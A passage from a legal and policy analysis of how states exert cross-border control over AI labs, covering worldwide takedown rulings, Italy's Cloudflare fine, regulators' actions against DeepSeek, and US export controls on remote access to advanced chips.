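Two years later the EU Court of Justice decided two cases on worldwide orders within ten days of each other. In *Google v. CNIL*, France's data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for applying the "right to be forgotten" only to its European search pages. This right lets people have some results removed from searches for their name. The Court held that EU law requires a search engine to remove results only from its versions for EU countries, and to take measures that at least seriously discourage users in the Union from reaching the links. The Court noted that many countries do not recognise the right, and that those that do may weigh privacy against access to information differently. It added that EU law does not prohibit a national authority from ordering worldwide removal. France's Council of State annulled the fine in 2020.

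*Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* concerned a post that insulted an Austrian Green politician. The Court held that EU law on hosts does not stop a national court from ordering Facebook to remove such a post worldwide, as long as the order respects international law. The two rulings can be reconciled, because in both the Court left it to national courts and authorities to decide whether to make worldwide orders. The Court did not decide in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* when such an order would be justified.

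On 13 May 2024, Australia's Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide videos from users worldwide. The videos showed a teenager stabbing a bishop during a live-streamed service in Sydney. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had ordered X to remove them. X geo-blocked them in Australia, but the Commissioner wanted them hidden from everyone because Australians could use VPNs to get around the block. Justice Kennett accepted that geo-blocking was imperfect. But the statute required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, and he did not think Parliament had meant this to include deciding what people in every other country could watch. He also noted evidence that an American court would be very unlikely to enforce the order. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

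| Case | Who asked for the order | Result | What counted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Equustek* (Canada, 2017) | A company whose competitor had disobeyed the court | Worldwide order upheld | Most sales were abroad, and the conduct was probably unlawful in most countries |
| *Google v. CNIL* (EU, 2019) | A privacy regulator | Worldwide removal not required, but not prohibited | Countries disagree about the right |
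| *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (EU, 2019) | A politician | Worldwide removal permitted | EU law on hosts sets no territorial limit |
| *eSafety v. X* (Australia, 2024) | A safety regulator | Worldwide order not extended | The statute required only reasonable steps, and other countries allowed the videos |

The Canadian and Australian courts both knew that some people would get around a local block. In *Equustek*, even a perfect block in Canada would have left most of the harm in place, because the claimant was losing sales all over the world. The Australian regulator was trying to protect people in Australia, and the block already covered most of them. An order against an AI lab could resemble either case. A company whose trade secrets the lab has stolen loses business everywhere, but a regulator worried about the answers a chatbot gives local teenagers can achieve most of its aim with a local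 block.

### Italy's fine on Cloudflare

A local order can also have effects abroad if the intermediary finds it hard to treat one country differently. Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1, answers over 200 billion queries a day, according to Namex's *A fine that could break the Internet in Italy*. In February 2025 Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, ordered Cloudflare to block a list of pirate sites, including through the resolver. The list contains more than 15,000 domain names and IP addresses, according to heise's *Cloudflare record fine*. Cloudflare refused to filter the resolver. In January 2026 AGCOM announced a fine of about €14.2 million. TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites* reports that this was 1% of the company's worldwide revenue.

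TechRadar's *Cloudflare loses appeal against piracy-blocking order in Italian court* reports that Cloudflare had argued in an earlier case in Milan that a block in the resolver "would apply globally to all users". After the fine, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, claimed in a post that *Cloudflare Defies Italy’s Piracy Shield* reproduces that Italy had demanded worldwide blocking. The law that AGCOM quotes in its order does not clearly support this. It requires companies to disable DNS lookups and traffic to the listed addresses, or to take other steps needed to keep the content from end users. Namex reports that Google complied by blocking the sites only in Italy. Cloudflare also warned that filtering would slow the resolver for everyone, which is a more plausible objection than the claim that a local block is impossible.

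In *Standing up for the open Internet*, Nemeroff and Terrell set out Cloudflare's other objections: private companies choose what to block, providers have 30 minutes to act, and no judge checks the list first. They also argue the law caps fines at 2% of revenue earned in Italy, which would have been about €140,000. If that is right, Cloudflare earns about €7 million a year in Italy, and the fine was about two years of that revenue. Prince threatened to remove the company's servers from Italian cities and drop plans for an office there. An intermediary that earns so little in a country can credibly threaten to leave, although leaving would not cancel the fine.

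Cloudflare appealed on 8 March 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*, it argued, among other things, that only the Portuguese regulator could act against it because its registered office is in Portugal. The administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, rejected all its challenges. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* dates the judgment to 24 June. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* reported the judgment on 18 July, along with Cloudflare's promise to appeal to Italy's Council of State.

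A court in Paris was more lenient on the same point. In April 2026 it had ordered Cloudflare to prevent access from France to pirate motor racing streams "by any effective means". Van der Sar, in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France*, reports that Cloudflare blocked only the sites that used its content network, and only on that network. The broadcaster Canal+ asked for penalties of €50,000 per site per day. On 17 September three judges refused, holding that an intermediary must take reasonable measures but may choose which ones. The order required a result within France and left the method to Cloudflare, so the company could comply without changing a service that people use worldwide.

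### When two states give opposite commands

An intermediary is in a harder position if obeying one state means breaking another's law. American courts first ask whether there is a real conflict. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), London insurers argued that American competition law should not apply to conduct that British law allowed. The Supreme Court found no conflict, because British law did not require the conduct, so the insurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. The court in British Columbia reasoned similarly when it refused to lift its order against Google.

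If there is a conflict, the court weighs several factors. The Supreme Court listed five in *Aérospatiale* (1987), in which two French aircraft makers refused to hand over documents about a crash in Iowa because a French statute forbade it:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the documents originated in the United States
- whether the claimant can get the information another way
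- how far each country's interests would suffer if it lost

The Ninth Circuit also considers the hardship to the company and how likely it is to obey. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), it upheld a fine of $10,000 a day on a Chinese company that refused to disclose its assets to a creditor, although Chinese secrecy law forbade disclosure. The creditor needed the information to collect its judgment and had no other way to get it. A foreign prohibition therefore doesn't automatically excuse a company from obeying an American court.

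Cloud providers faced the same problem in a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013, in a drugs case. Microsoft could have copied them from the United States but refused, arguing that the warrant did not reach data in Ireland. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress ended the dispute by passing the CLOUD Act. The Act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. A provider can ask a court to cancel the demand if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and if disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. The UK and Australia have such agreements. In other cases, the provider can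 still rely on the general balancing factors.

The Act covers access to data and does not authorise a court to order a model's deletion. But it shows that a state can require a provider to act on computers abroad if the provider controls them from within that state, and that legislators can build comity into the procedure.

Some states forbid compliance in advance. Under the French statute in *Aérospatiale*, giving commercial information to a foreign court outside the treaty channels can bring up to six months in prison. China's Data Security Law bars companies from handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A 1996 EU regulation forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, and the UK's 1980 statute against multiplied damages also lets ministers prohibit compliance with some foreign orders. An intermediary bound by such a law has a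 better argument than Google had in 2018, because it must refuse to comply, whereas Google was only free to refuse. The argument is weaker if the state seldom enforces the law, and American judges know that French prosecutors have hardly ever used theirs.

### Two orders to a cloud host

Suppose a Shanghai lab rents computers in Virginia and Singapore from an American cloud provider that also has offices and many customers in Toronto. The lab has ignored an Ontario injunction against producing images of a studio's characters. The studio asks the Ontario court to order the provider to stop serving the model to users in Canada.

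That order would probably survive an appeal in Canada and any challenge abroad. No other state is likely to require the provider to serve Canadians, so it can obey without breaking a foreign law, and users elsewhere keep the service. The provider can refuse requests from Canadian internet addresses and close accounts with Canadian billing details. These measures would miss some Canadian users, such as those of a foreign app that forwards requests through its own servers. Courts have accepted gaps of that size, and the studio could also seek an order against the app.

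Now suppose the studio asks the court to make the provider delete its copies of the weights everywhere. Under *Equustek*, a Canadian court has the power to consider this, but most of the reasons for the order in that case do not apply here. Removing a search result took Google almost no effort, and Google could restore it in a minute. Deletion would end a paying customer's service in countries where the model may be lawful, and if the Ontario court later reversed the order, the provider could not restore the weights without a fresh copy from the lab. The lab would presumably have that copy in Shanghai and could take it to another host, so the order might achieve little.

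An order to delete the weights is also more likely to create a real conflict with foreign law. An American court hearing a related case could order the provider to preserve the weights as evidence, and the provider could not obey both courts. The *Equustek* majority described evidence of such a conflict as a reason to change an order. The provider might also ask a court in California for protection under section 230, arguing that the weights are the lab's content and not its own. That would be a new use of the statute, and the statute's exception for intellectual property claims might defeat the argument.

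Even so, an American ruling would not protect the provider's business in Toronto. Ontario could fine the Canadian operation until the provider deleted the weights in Virginia, and leaving Canada would be much harder for a large cloud provider than withdrawing a DNS resolver from France was for Cisco. A worldwide order might therefore work even if no foreign court would enforce it, which is a reason for the issuing court to be careful.

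The case for deletion is stronger if the weights are unlawful nearly everywhere, for instance because the lab stole them from a competitor or built the model to produce images of child abuse. The claimant's harm would then extend beyond Canada, as Equustek's did, and few states would object to the order. Before trial, though, the court could get most of the benefit by ordering the provider to stop running the model and keep one sealed copy, so that a later judge could reverse the decision.

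## What happened when regulators acted against DeepSeek?

Data protection authorities in more than ten countries questioned DeepSeek, warned people about it or acted against it in 2025. The company, founded in Hangzhou in 2023, released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, and within days its free app passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. DeepSeek kept its users' data in China and had no office in any of the regulators' countries. Because it had no European establishment, no single EU authority took the lead, and each could open its own case.

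### Italy

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it wrote to the two companies that run the DeepSeek service, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, to ask what personal data they collected, where it came from, why they needed it and whether they kept it in China (Garante Privacy, 2025). Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* reports that the Garante also asked how DeepSeek informed people whose data it had scraped from the web.

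DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU data protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian stores. On 30 January the Garante rejected the legal argument and issued an urgent order, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) reproduces in Italian and English. The order required both companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately or face fines and a criminal penalty.

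The Garante had found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but Italians could still open the website, and anyone already registered could log in. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, though it attributed this to cyberattacks rather than to anything in Italy. The Garante concluded from these facts that the companies "unquestionably" offered their service to people in Italy.

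That conclusion was probably right, but the reasoning is thin. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and under its preamble, having a website that is accessible there is not enough to show that a company does so. DeepSeek could have pointed out that its privacy policy was only in English and that it charged Italians nothing. But it had supplied an app through the Italian app stores, and it kept serving Italian account holders after saying it was not in the Italian market. Companies based abroad had 60 days to challenge the order in an Italian court, but Christakis and Raj, whose history of the case runs to January 2026, mention no challenge.

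DeepSeek itself seems to have removed the app from Italian app stores. The company said it had done so, and the app had disappeared before the Garante issued its order, which was not addressed to Apple or Google. Silicon UK reported that the app remained in app stores in other EU countries and the UK, which is consistent with the developer choosing to withdraw from one country.

Garante Privacy announced its order in a press release titled *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025), but nobody blocked the website. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the Garante later wrote to AIIP, an association of internet providers, to point out that the service was unlawful. It did not ask the providers to block DeepSeek, because Italian law provides for blocking in cases of copyright infringement and illegal betting but not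 for breaches of privacy law. AIIP said it was open to discussion but would block nothing without a legal duty. Its members did not include the large providers TIM, WindTre and Fastweb.

To get around this, the Garante was considering seeking help from AGCOM, the communications regulator that later fined Cloudflare, or asking Parliament for a new power. Longo doubted that AGCOM's powers under the Digital Services Act would cover privacy. The order was still in force a year after it was issued, and Christakis and Raj record no instruction to internet providers.

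### South Korea

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the country's privacy regulator, emailed DeepSeek its questions on 31 January. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean legal requirements into account when it launched worldwide, an answer quite unlike the one it had given Italy two days earlier.

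On 15 February, at the PIPC's suggestion, DeepSeek withdrew from the Korean app stores. This stopped new downloads, but existing users could keep using the app. The PIPC then inspected the service and found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company in the group that owns TikTok, without telling users or asking for their consent. DeepSeek had also not checked users' ages, although its terms barred children under 14.

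DeepSeek fixed most of this during the inspection. In March it gave users a way to keep their prompts out of training and submitted a privacy policy in Korean. It also introduced age checks, and on 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. The PIPC published its findings on 24 April, with recommendations that became binding when DeepSeek accepted them. One was to delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano Engine. Downloads resumed on 28 April, just over ten weeks after they stopped. The PIPC planned to inspect the company at least twice a year from then on.

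### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection told DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop transferring data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the Commissioner reported the app as illegal content to the Irish companies that run Apple's and Google's stores in Europe.

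The Commissioner used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to a platform. The platform must consider the report carefully but does not have to agree with it. Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025) reported in September that Google had refused. According to Christakis and Raj, neither company removed the app, and Germans could still download it in January 2026.

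Apple and Google took little legal risk by refusing. A report can make a platform liable for leaving content up, but only if a careful company could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. Specialists disagreed about whether DeepSeek had broken the rule that the Commissioner cited. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a "transfer" requires one company to send data to another, so no transfer occurs when a German types a question directly into a Chinese company's app. Christakis and Raj argue that the Garante had a stronger argument when it objected to the security of data kept in China. The Commissioner could answer that DeepSeek passed data on to separate Chinese firms, as the PIPC had found in South Korea, but an app store could hardly verify that from a letter.

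The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that such notices turn Apple and Google into judges of complicated privacy disputes and could leave an app illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. Berlin's Commissioner also had no power to make the stores comply with the Digital Services Act. Both store operators are in Ireland, so that power belongs to the Irish regulator and the European Commission.

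### The Italian competition authority

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In June 2025 it opened a case against the same two DeepSeek companies for not warning users clearly enough that the chatbot can "hallucinate", or present false statements as fact. It closed the case at the start of January 2026 without finding a breach, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more prominent warnings. If DeepSeek breaks those commitments, AGCM can fine it up to €10 million.

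AGCM's case is further evidence that DeepSeek's service was still reaching Italians months after the supposed block, because DeepSeek would have had no Italian users to warn if it had obeyed the Garante.

DeepSeek's position had been shifting for some time before it decided to negotiate. Two weeks after the Garante's order, it added a section to its privacy policy setting out European users' rights and its legal grounds for using their data. In May 2025 it appointed a representative in Vienna, after the Greek authority told it to. Although DeepSeek had said in January that European law did not cover it, it was acting as though the law did by the time AGCM opened its case.

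AGCM may also have had more leverage than the Garante. EU rules on cooperation between consumer authorities require member states to give those authorities the power to have access to a website restricted as a last resort. But that power is meant for cases where consumers risk serious harm, and an inadequate warning would have been weak grounds for using it. A simpler explanation is that the commitments required very little of DeepSeek and ended the case without a fine or a finding against it.

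### Which demands DeepSeek met

The same explanation fits the other cases. The table lists each authority's main demand and whether DeepSeek could have met it without moving its users' data out of China.

| Authority | Main demand | Possible with the data still in China? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante (Italy) | Stop processing the data of people in Italy | No, short of leaving Italy | App withdrawn, website still open |
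| PIPC (South Korea) | Stop sharing prompts, let users refuse training, check ages, publish a Korean policy | Yes | Met within three months |
| Greek data protection authority | Appoint an EU representative | Yes | Met within about a week |
| Berlin Commissioner | Withdraw the apps, end the transfers or make them lawful | Probably not, short of leaving the German stores | Not met |
| AGCM (Italy) | Warn users about false answers | Yes | Binding commitments |

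DeepSeek met the three demands that let it keep its servers where they were, but did not fully meet the two that would have required it to move the data or leave the country.

Christakis and Raj explain the contrast between Europe and South Korea differently. They point first to the reputation the PIPC had gained by ordering the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay. They also cite South Korea's stricter rule on who can represent a foreign company. Finally, they suggest South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any one European country.

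The PIPC's reputation may well have made DeepSeek more careful, although an order to destroy a model would have been hard to enforce in Hangzhou. The rule on representatives explains little, because it helps only against a company that already has a Korean subsidiary. The commercial argument is plausible but hard to check, and the EU as a whole is a much larger market than South Korea. Unlike these three explanations, the cost of compliance explains why DeepSeek cooperated with the Greek authority and with AGCM. Five cases can't settle the matter, though, and the Korean regulator differed from the European ones in its demands and its reputation.

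An earlier Italian case supports the view that incentives mattered more than legal powers. In March 2023 the Garante issued a similar urgent order against ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no office in the EU either. OpenAI itself cut off Italian users, improved its privacy notices and let people object to the use of their data for training. The Garante lifted the order within weeks. It had much the same powers over both companies, but OpenAI was selling subscriptions, wanted European business and could satisfy the Garante without rebuilding its service.

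### Governments as customers

A state doesn't need jurisdiction over a lab to stop its own officials from using the lab's products. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek on 24 January 2025. Four days later the Pentagon began blocking the service on its networks, after finding that staff had been using it for about two days. Australia, Canada, Taiwan, Belgium, the Netherlands and South Korea restricted it on government devices. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) lists South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries among those that blocked it.

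The main development later in 2026 was a similar measure, a US Department of Homeland Security order for federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order to late July, although the department made it public only on 19 October. Nagle (2026) also notes the delay in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*.

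The department acted under a 2018 statute on the security of federal supply chains. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. But the order also covers other companies' products that build on DeepSeek's technology, so an American software firm must replace the model before selling such a product to a federal agency. The restriction on these products probably matters more than the ban on DeepSeek's own, which many agencies had already stopped using. The government can enforce that restriction through contracts with American suppliers, even if DeepSeek does not cooperate.

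Many private companies restricted DeepSeek without being ordered to. Samsung and LG restricted it on their networks, Toyota and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries banned employees from using it, and Australia's largest telecoms companies barred it from work devices after their government did.

### Did any of this slow DeepSeek's growth?

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation held DeepSeek back in the West but did nothing to stop it elsewhere. The figures they cite don't establish either claim.

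The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from the model-hosting platform Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. This figure counts copies of model files, which mostly go to developers and automated systems, not people using the chatbot. The Garante and the Berlin Commissioner were trying to restrict the chatbot and had not asked Hugging Face to remove anything, so the figure isn't evidence that their measures failed.

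In January 2026, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria and 18% in Ethiopia. Its share was low in North America and most of Europe. Microsoft generally bases its estimates of AI use on data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries, so they may not measure use well on phones that come with DeepSeek installed. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and has banned its own employees from using the app. Still, the differences between countries are too large for measurement error to explain them all.

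Regulation may not have caused these differences. DeepSeek did best where American services are restricted or too expensive for most people. In Europe and North America, people could easily use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude instead, and might have done so even if no regulator had acted. DeepSeek's share was also low in the United States, where no authority stopped the public from using it.

A better test would compare Italy with a similar country whose regulator left DeepSeek's app in the stores, such as Spain:

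effect of the Italian measures = (change in use in Italy) − (change in use in Spain)

Both changes would be measured from just before 28 January 2025 to some months later. Subtracting one from the other removes whatever affected both countries, such as the fading of the initial excitement about R1. Christakis and Raj cite no study that makes this comparison. It would mainly measure the effect of the app's removal from the Italian stores, since the website stayed open.

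South Korea's ten-week suspension of downloads must have reduced new installations from the app stores. Existing users were unaffected and downloads then resumed, so the lasting effect on use was probably small. However, the PIPC had wanted to change how DeepSeek handled data, and it succeeded.

### What the case can tell us about other labs

DeepSeek is unusually hard for regulators to pressure by threatening to shut it out of their markets. Its chatbot is free, so cutting off payments would not have threatened the service most people used. It could also grow in countries where its American competitors were absent. A lab that depends on subscriptions or contracts with European businesses would lose more by being shut out, and would probably do more to avoid it.

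DeepSeek was also small, reportedly with fewer than 200 employees when it released R1. Christakis and Raj suggest that some of its early failures may reflect a shortage of lawyers rather than a decision to defy regulators. If so, larger Chinese technology groups with compliance departments should be easier to deal with from the start.

The case provides little evidence about how well the stronger tools work. None of the actions that Christakis and Raj describe ended in a fine on DeepSeek, so nobody has tested whether it would pay one. None of the authorities obtained a binding order against an app store or internet provider either. Apple and Google ignored a request from Berlin, but they removed TikTok in the United States when a statute exposed them to enormous penalties, and there is no reason to think they would have ignored a court order about DeepSeek.

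## How far does control over compute reach?

DeepSeek could refuse to move its users' data partly because it kept the data on computers in China, where no European regulator can give orders. Many labs depend more on other companies. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. A state that can't reach a lab may still be able to reach the company that rents chips to it, the data center that houses them or the firm that sells them.

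### What each kind of control rests on

A state can order a cloud company to stop serving a lab if it has jurisdiction over the company. Doing business in the state is usually enough, as it was for Google in British Columbia. The company's home state also has jurisdiction based on nationality. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2025) explains that international law lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. The United States can therefore make rules for Amazon's machines in Frankfurt. In either case, a domestic law must authorise the court or regulator to make the order, and the company's own staff must carry it out.

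A state's physical power over a data centre depends on where the data centre is. German police could enter the Frankfurt building and switch off the machines without a foreign court's help, whoever owned them and wherever the customers were. But a large data centre serves many customers, so shutting it down would affect others besides the lab.

Export controls depend on where a chip, or the technology behind it, comes from. A company that ships an American chip abroad, and anyone who later resells it, must obey American rules about who may receive it. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the United States also claims control over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. That includes Nvidia's chips, which are designed in California and mostly made in Taiwan.

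Other countries have disputed this kind of claim. In 1982 the United States banned the supply of equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including by foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, cited the ban when it refused to deliver an order to a French buyer. A court in The Hague held that international law did not allow the United States to regulate the sale, and told Sensor to deliver.

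A Malaysian court could take the same view of a contract between a local data centre and a Chinese lab. That would help the data centre little, because the court couldn't make Nvidia sell it more chips. The United States can enforce its rules abroad mainly because it has power over Nvidia at home. Chip controls therefore also depend on jurisdiction, but over the supplier rather than the lab.

### Cloud providers as regulators' agents

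Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed using cloud companies to regulate the most advanced AI models. They gave the companies four roles:

- *Securers* protect models and data from theft.
- *Record keepers* keep information about who uses how much compute.
- *Verifiers* check customers' identities and whether their activities match what they have reported.
- *Enforcers* cut off customers who break the rules, for instance by training a large model without a required licence.

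Governments already ask something similar of airlines, which check passengers' identities and stop some from boarding, and of banks, which look for money laundering.

Heim and colleagues thought most of this was technically feasible. A cloud company has billing records and basic data on how customers use its hardware, which probably let it tell a large training run from inference and estimate how much compute the run has used. It can't see what data a lab is training on, or whether the lab has run a particular safety test, without access to the lab's code and data. A cloud company could therefore enforce a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a ban on training with Disney's films or Italians' faces.

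The proposal is now mainly of historical interest because the US order it built on is no longer in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained very capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

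A set of duties attached to chips replaced it. A week before the revocation, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule required cloud companies, in some cases, to ask whether a customer planned to export the model it had trained, and to apply for a licence if so. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

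In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to sell the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China by replacing a presumption against licences with case-by-case review. But the seller has to describe how the buyer checks its own customers and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, list any remote users in China, Belarus, Cuba and certain other countries.

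These duties include the record-keeping and identity checks that Heim and colleagues wanted, but for the narrower purpose of establishing who uses American chips and whether they use them for military or other forbidden ends. They don't cover whether a model is safe or breaks another country's copyright or privacy law. The American government now deals with the safety of new models mostly by approaching the labs directly.

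### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

Until recently a Chinese lab that couldn't import an advanced Nvidia chip could lawfully rent one in Malaysia. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the gap. BIS then narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on chips.

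The rule applies to the chips, as earlier controls did. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking how the chips will be used.

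Compute is significant above a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

That threshold is low for AI training. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 chips of similar speed, more than two and a half times the threshold. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so a lab can't avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips at each.

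An older weakness of export controls is that they govern sales, whereas a chip already in a data centre can run for years. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needed a licence under the earlier rules, wherever it was. But Holland & Knight (2026) note that the guidance did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

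The November rule goes further by relying on American export law's definition of a transfer, which includes a change in an item's use or user. A Malaysian data centre that bought its chips to serve local banks therefore needs a licence to rent a thousand of them to a Shanghai lab, even though the chips stay in Malaysia. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, and the 2009 opinion gives data centres a good argument that renting was lawful at the time.

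The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt from that requirement if the sellers report the transactions.

The licence requirement for remote access has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. This exception may be hard to police because, as Epoch AI points out, many recommenders now run on large transformer models, the same broad type as chatbots. To know whether a Chinese customer qualifies, a data centre may need to find out what the customer is running on its chips, which would make the data centre a verifier in Heim and colleagues' sense.

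A Malaysian data centre with no American assets is a company abroad, so BIS would have as much trouble collecting a fine from it as Ofcom has had with 4chan. But the data centre's operator will want new chips every few years, whereas 4chan needs nothing from the British government. Under the rule, data centres that don't get a licence "may face future export restrictions". BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing, so their governments have a reason to help.

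### The reported effect on Moonshot

Moonshot, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute.

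This forecast comes from unnamed sources and was published a week after the rule took effect. It assumes a complete loss of access, but BIS may still grant licences. A rival lab, Z.AI, had already missed its November target for its GLM-5.5 model. One source attributed the delay partly to better defences against *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and thought the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

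Early signs suggest that data centre operators are taking the rule seriously. The Business Times reports that some in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% to $7.19 between the end of October and late November. That is consistent with a drop in Chinese demand, but a few weeks of data from one index is weak evidence.

Even if Moonshot's own forecast is right, the rule would delay its next models but leave the current ones available. American export controls worked faster and more completely against a domestic lab. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in October that such actions amount to a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order on AI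 testing states that it does not create one.

Anthropic has its headquarters, managers and most important suppliers in the United States. If it had refused, the government could have fined it or prosecuted its staff without needing a data centre's cooperation. The same department could use the same body of law to stop a released model in California, but it can only make it harder for a lab in Beijing to build its next model.

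### One lab and four states

Suppose an Italian regulator finds that a lab in India has broken European data protection law. The lab rents its chips in a Malaysian data centre from an American cloud company, which also has customers in Italy. (With a Chinese lab, the November rule might settle the matter before Italy did anything.)

| State | What it has a hold on | While the lab trains the model | While the model answers requests |
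|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | The cloud company's Italian business | Can order the company to stop the work, if the law allows it and the regulator finds out in time | Can order the company to refuse requests from Italy |
| India | The lab | Can stop the work and have every copy deleted | Can have the model changed or withdrawn everywhere |
| Malaysia | The building and the machines | Can switch the machines off, until the lab resumes elsewhere | Can switch the service off, until the lab moves it |
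| United States | The cloud company and the supply of chips | Can order the company to stop, or refuse a chip licence, if American law provides for it | The same, for as long as the lab uses American companies or needs new chips |

India has the most power but perhaps the least reason to use it, since the complaint comes from Italians. Malaysia and the United States can each stop the service, but breaking Italian or EU law is not in itself an offence in either country. Italy would have to ask for help, which either government could refuse.

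The regulator can then act only through the cloud company. Its Italian subsidiary probably sells contracts and doesn't control machines in Malaysia, so the regulator would need jurisdiction over the company that controls them, and would rely on the group wanting to keep its Italian business.

Timing makes it hard to use control over compute against training. A training run may last a few months, and the regulator usually learns what went into a model only after the lab has released it, if ever. Even an order that arrives in time may achieve little, because labs save copies of the model during training and can resume from the latest one on other machines.

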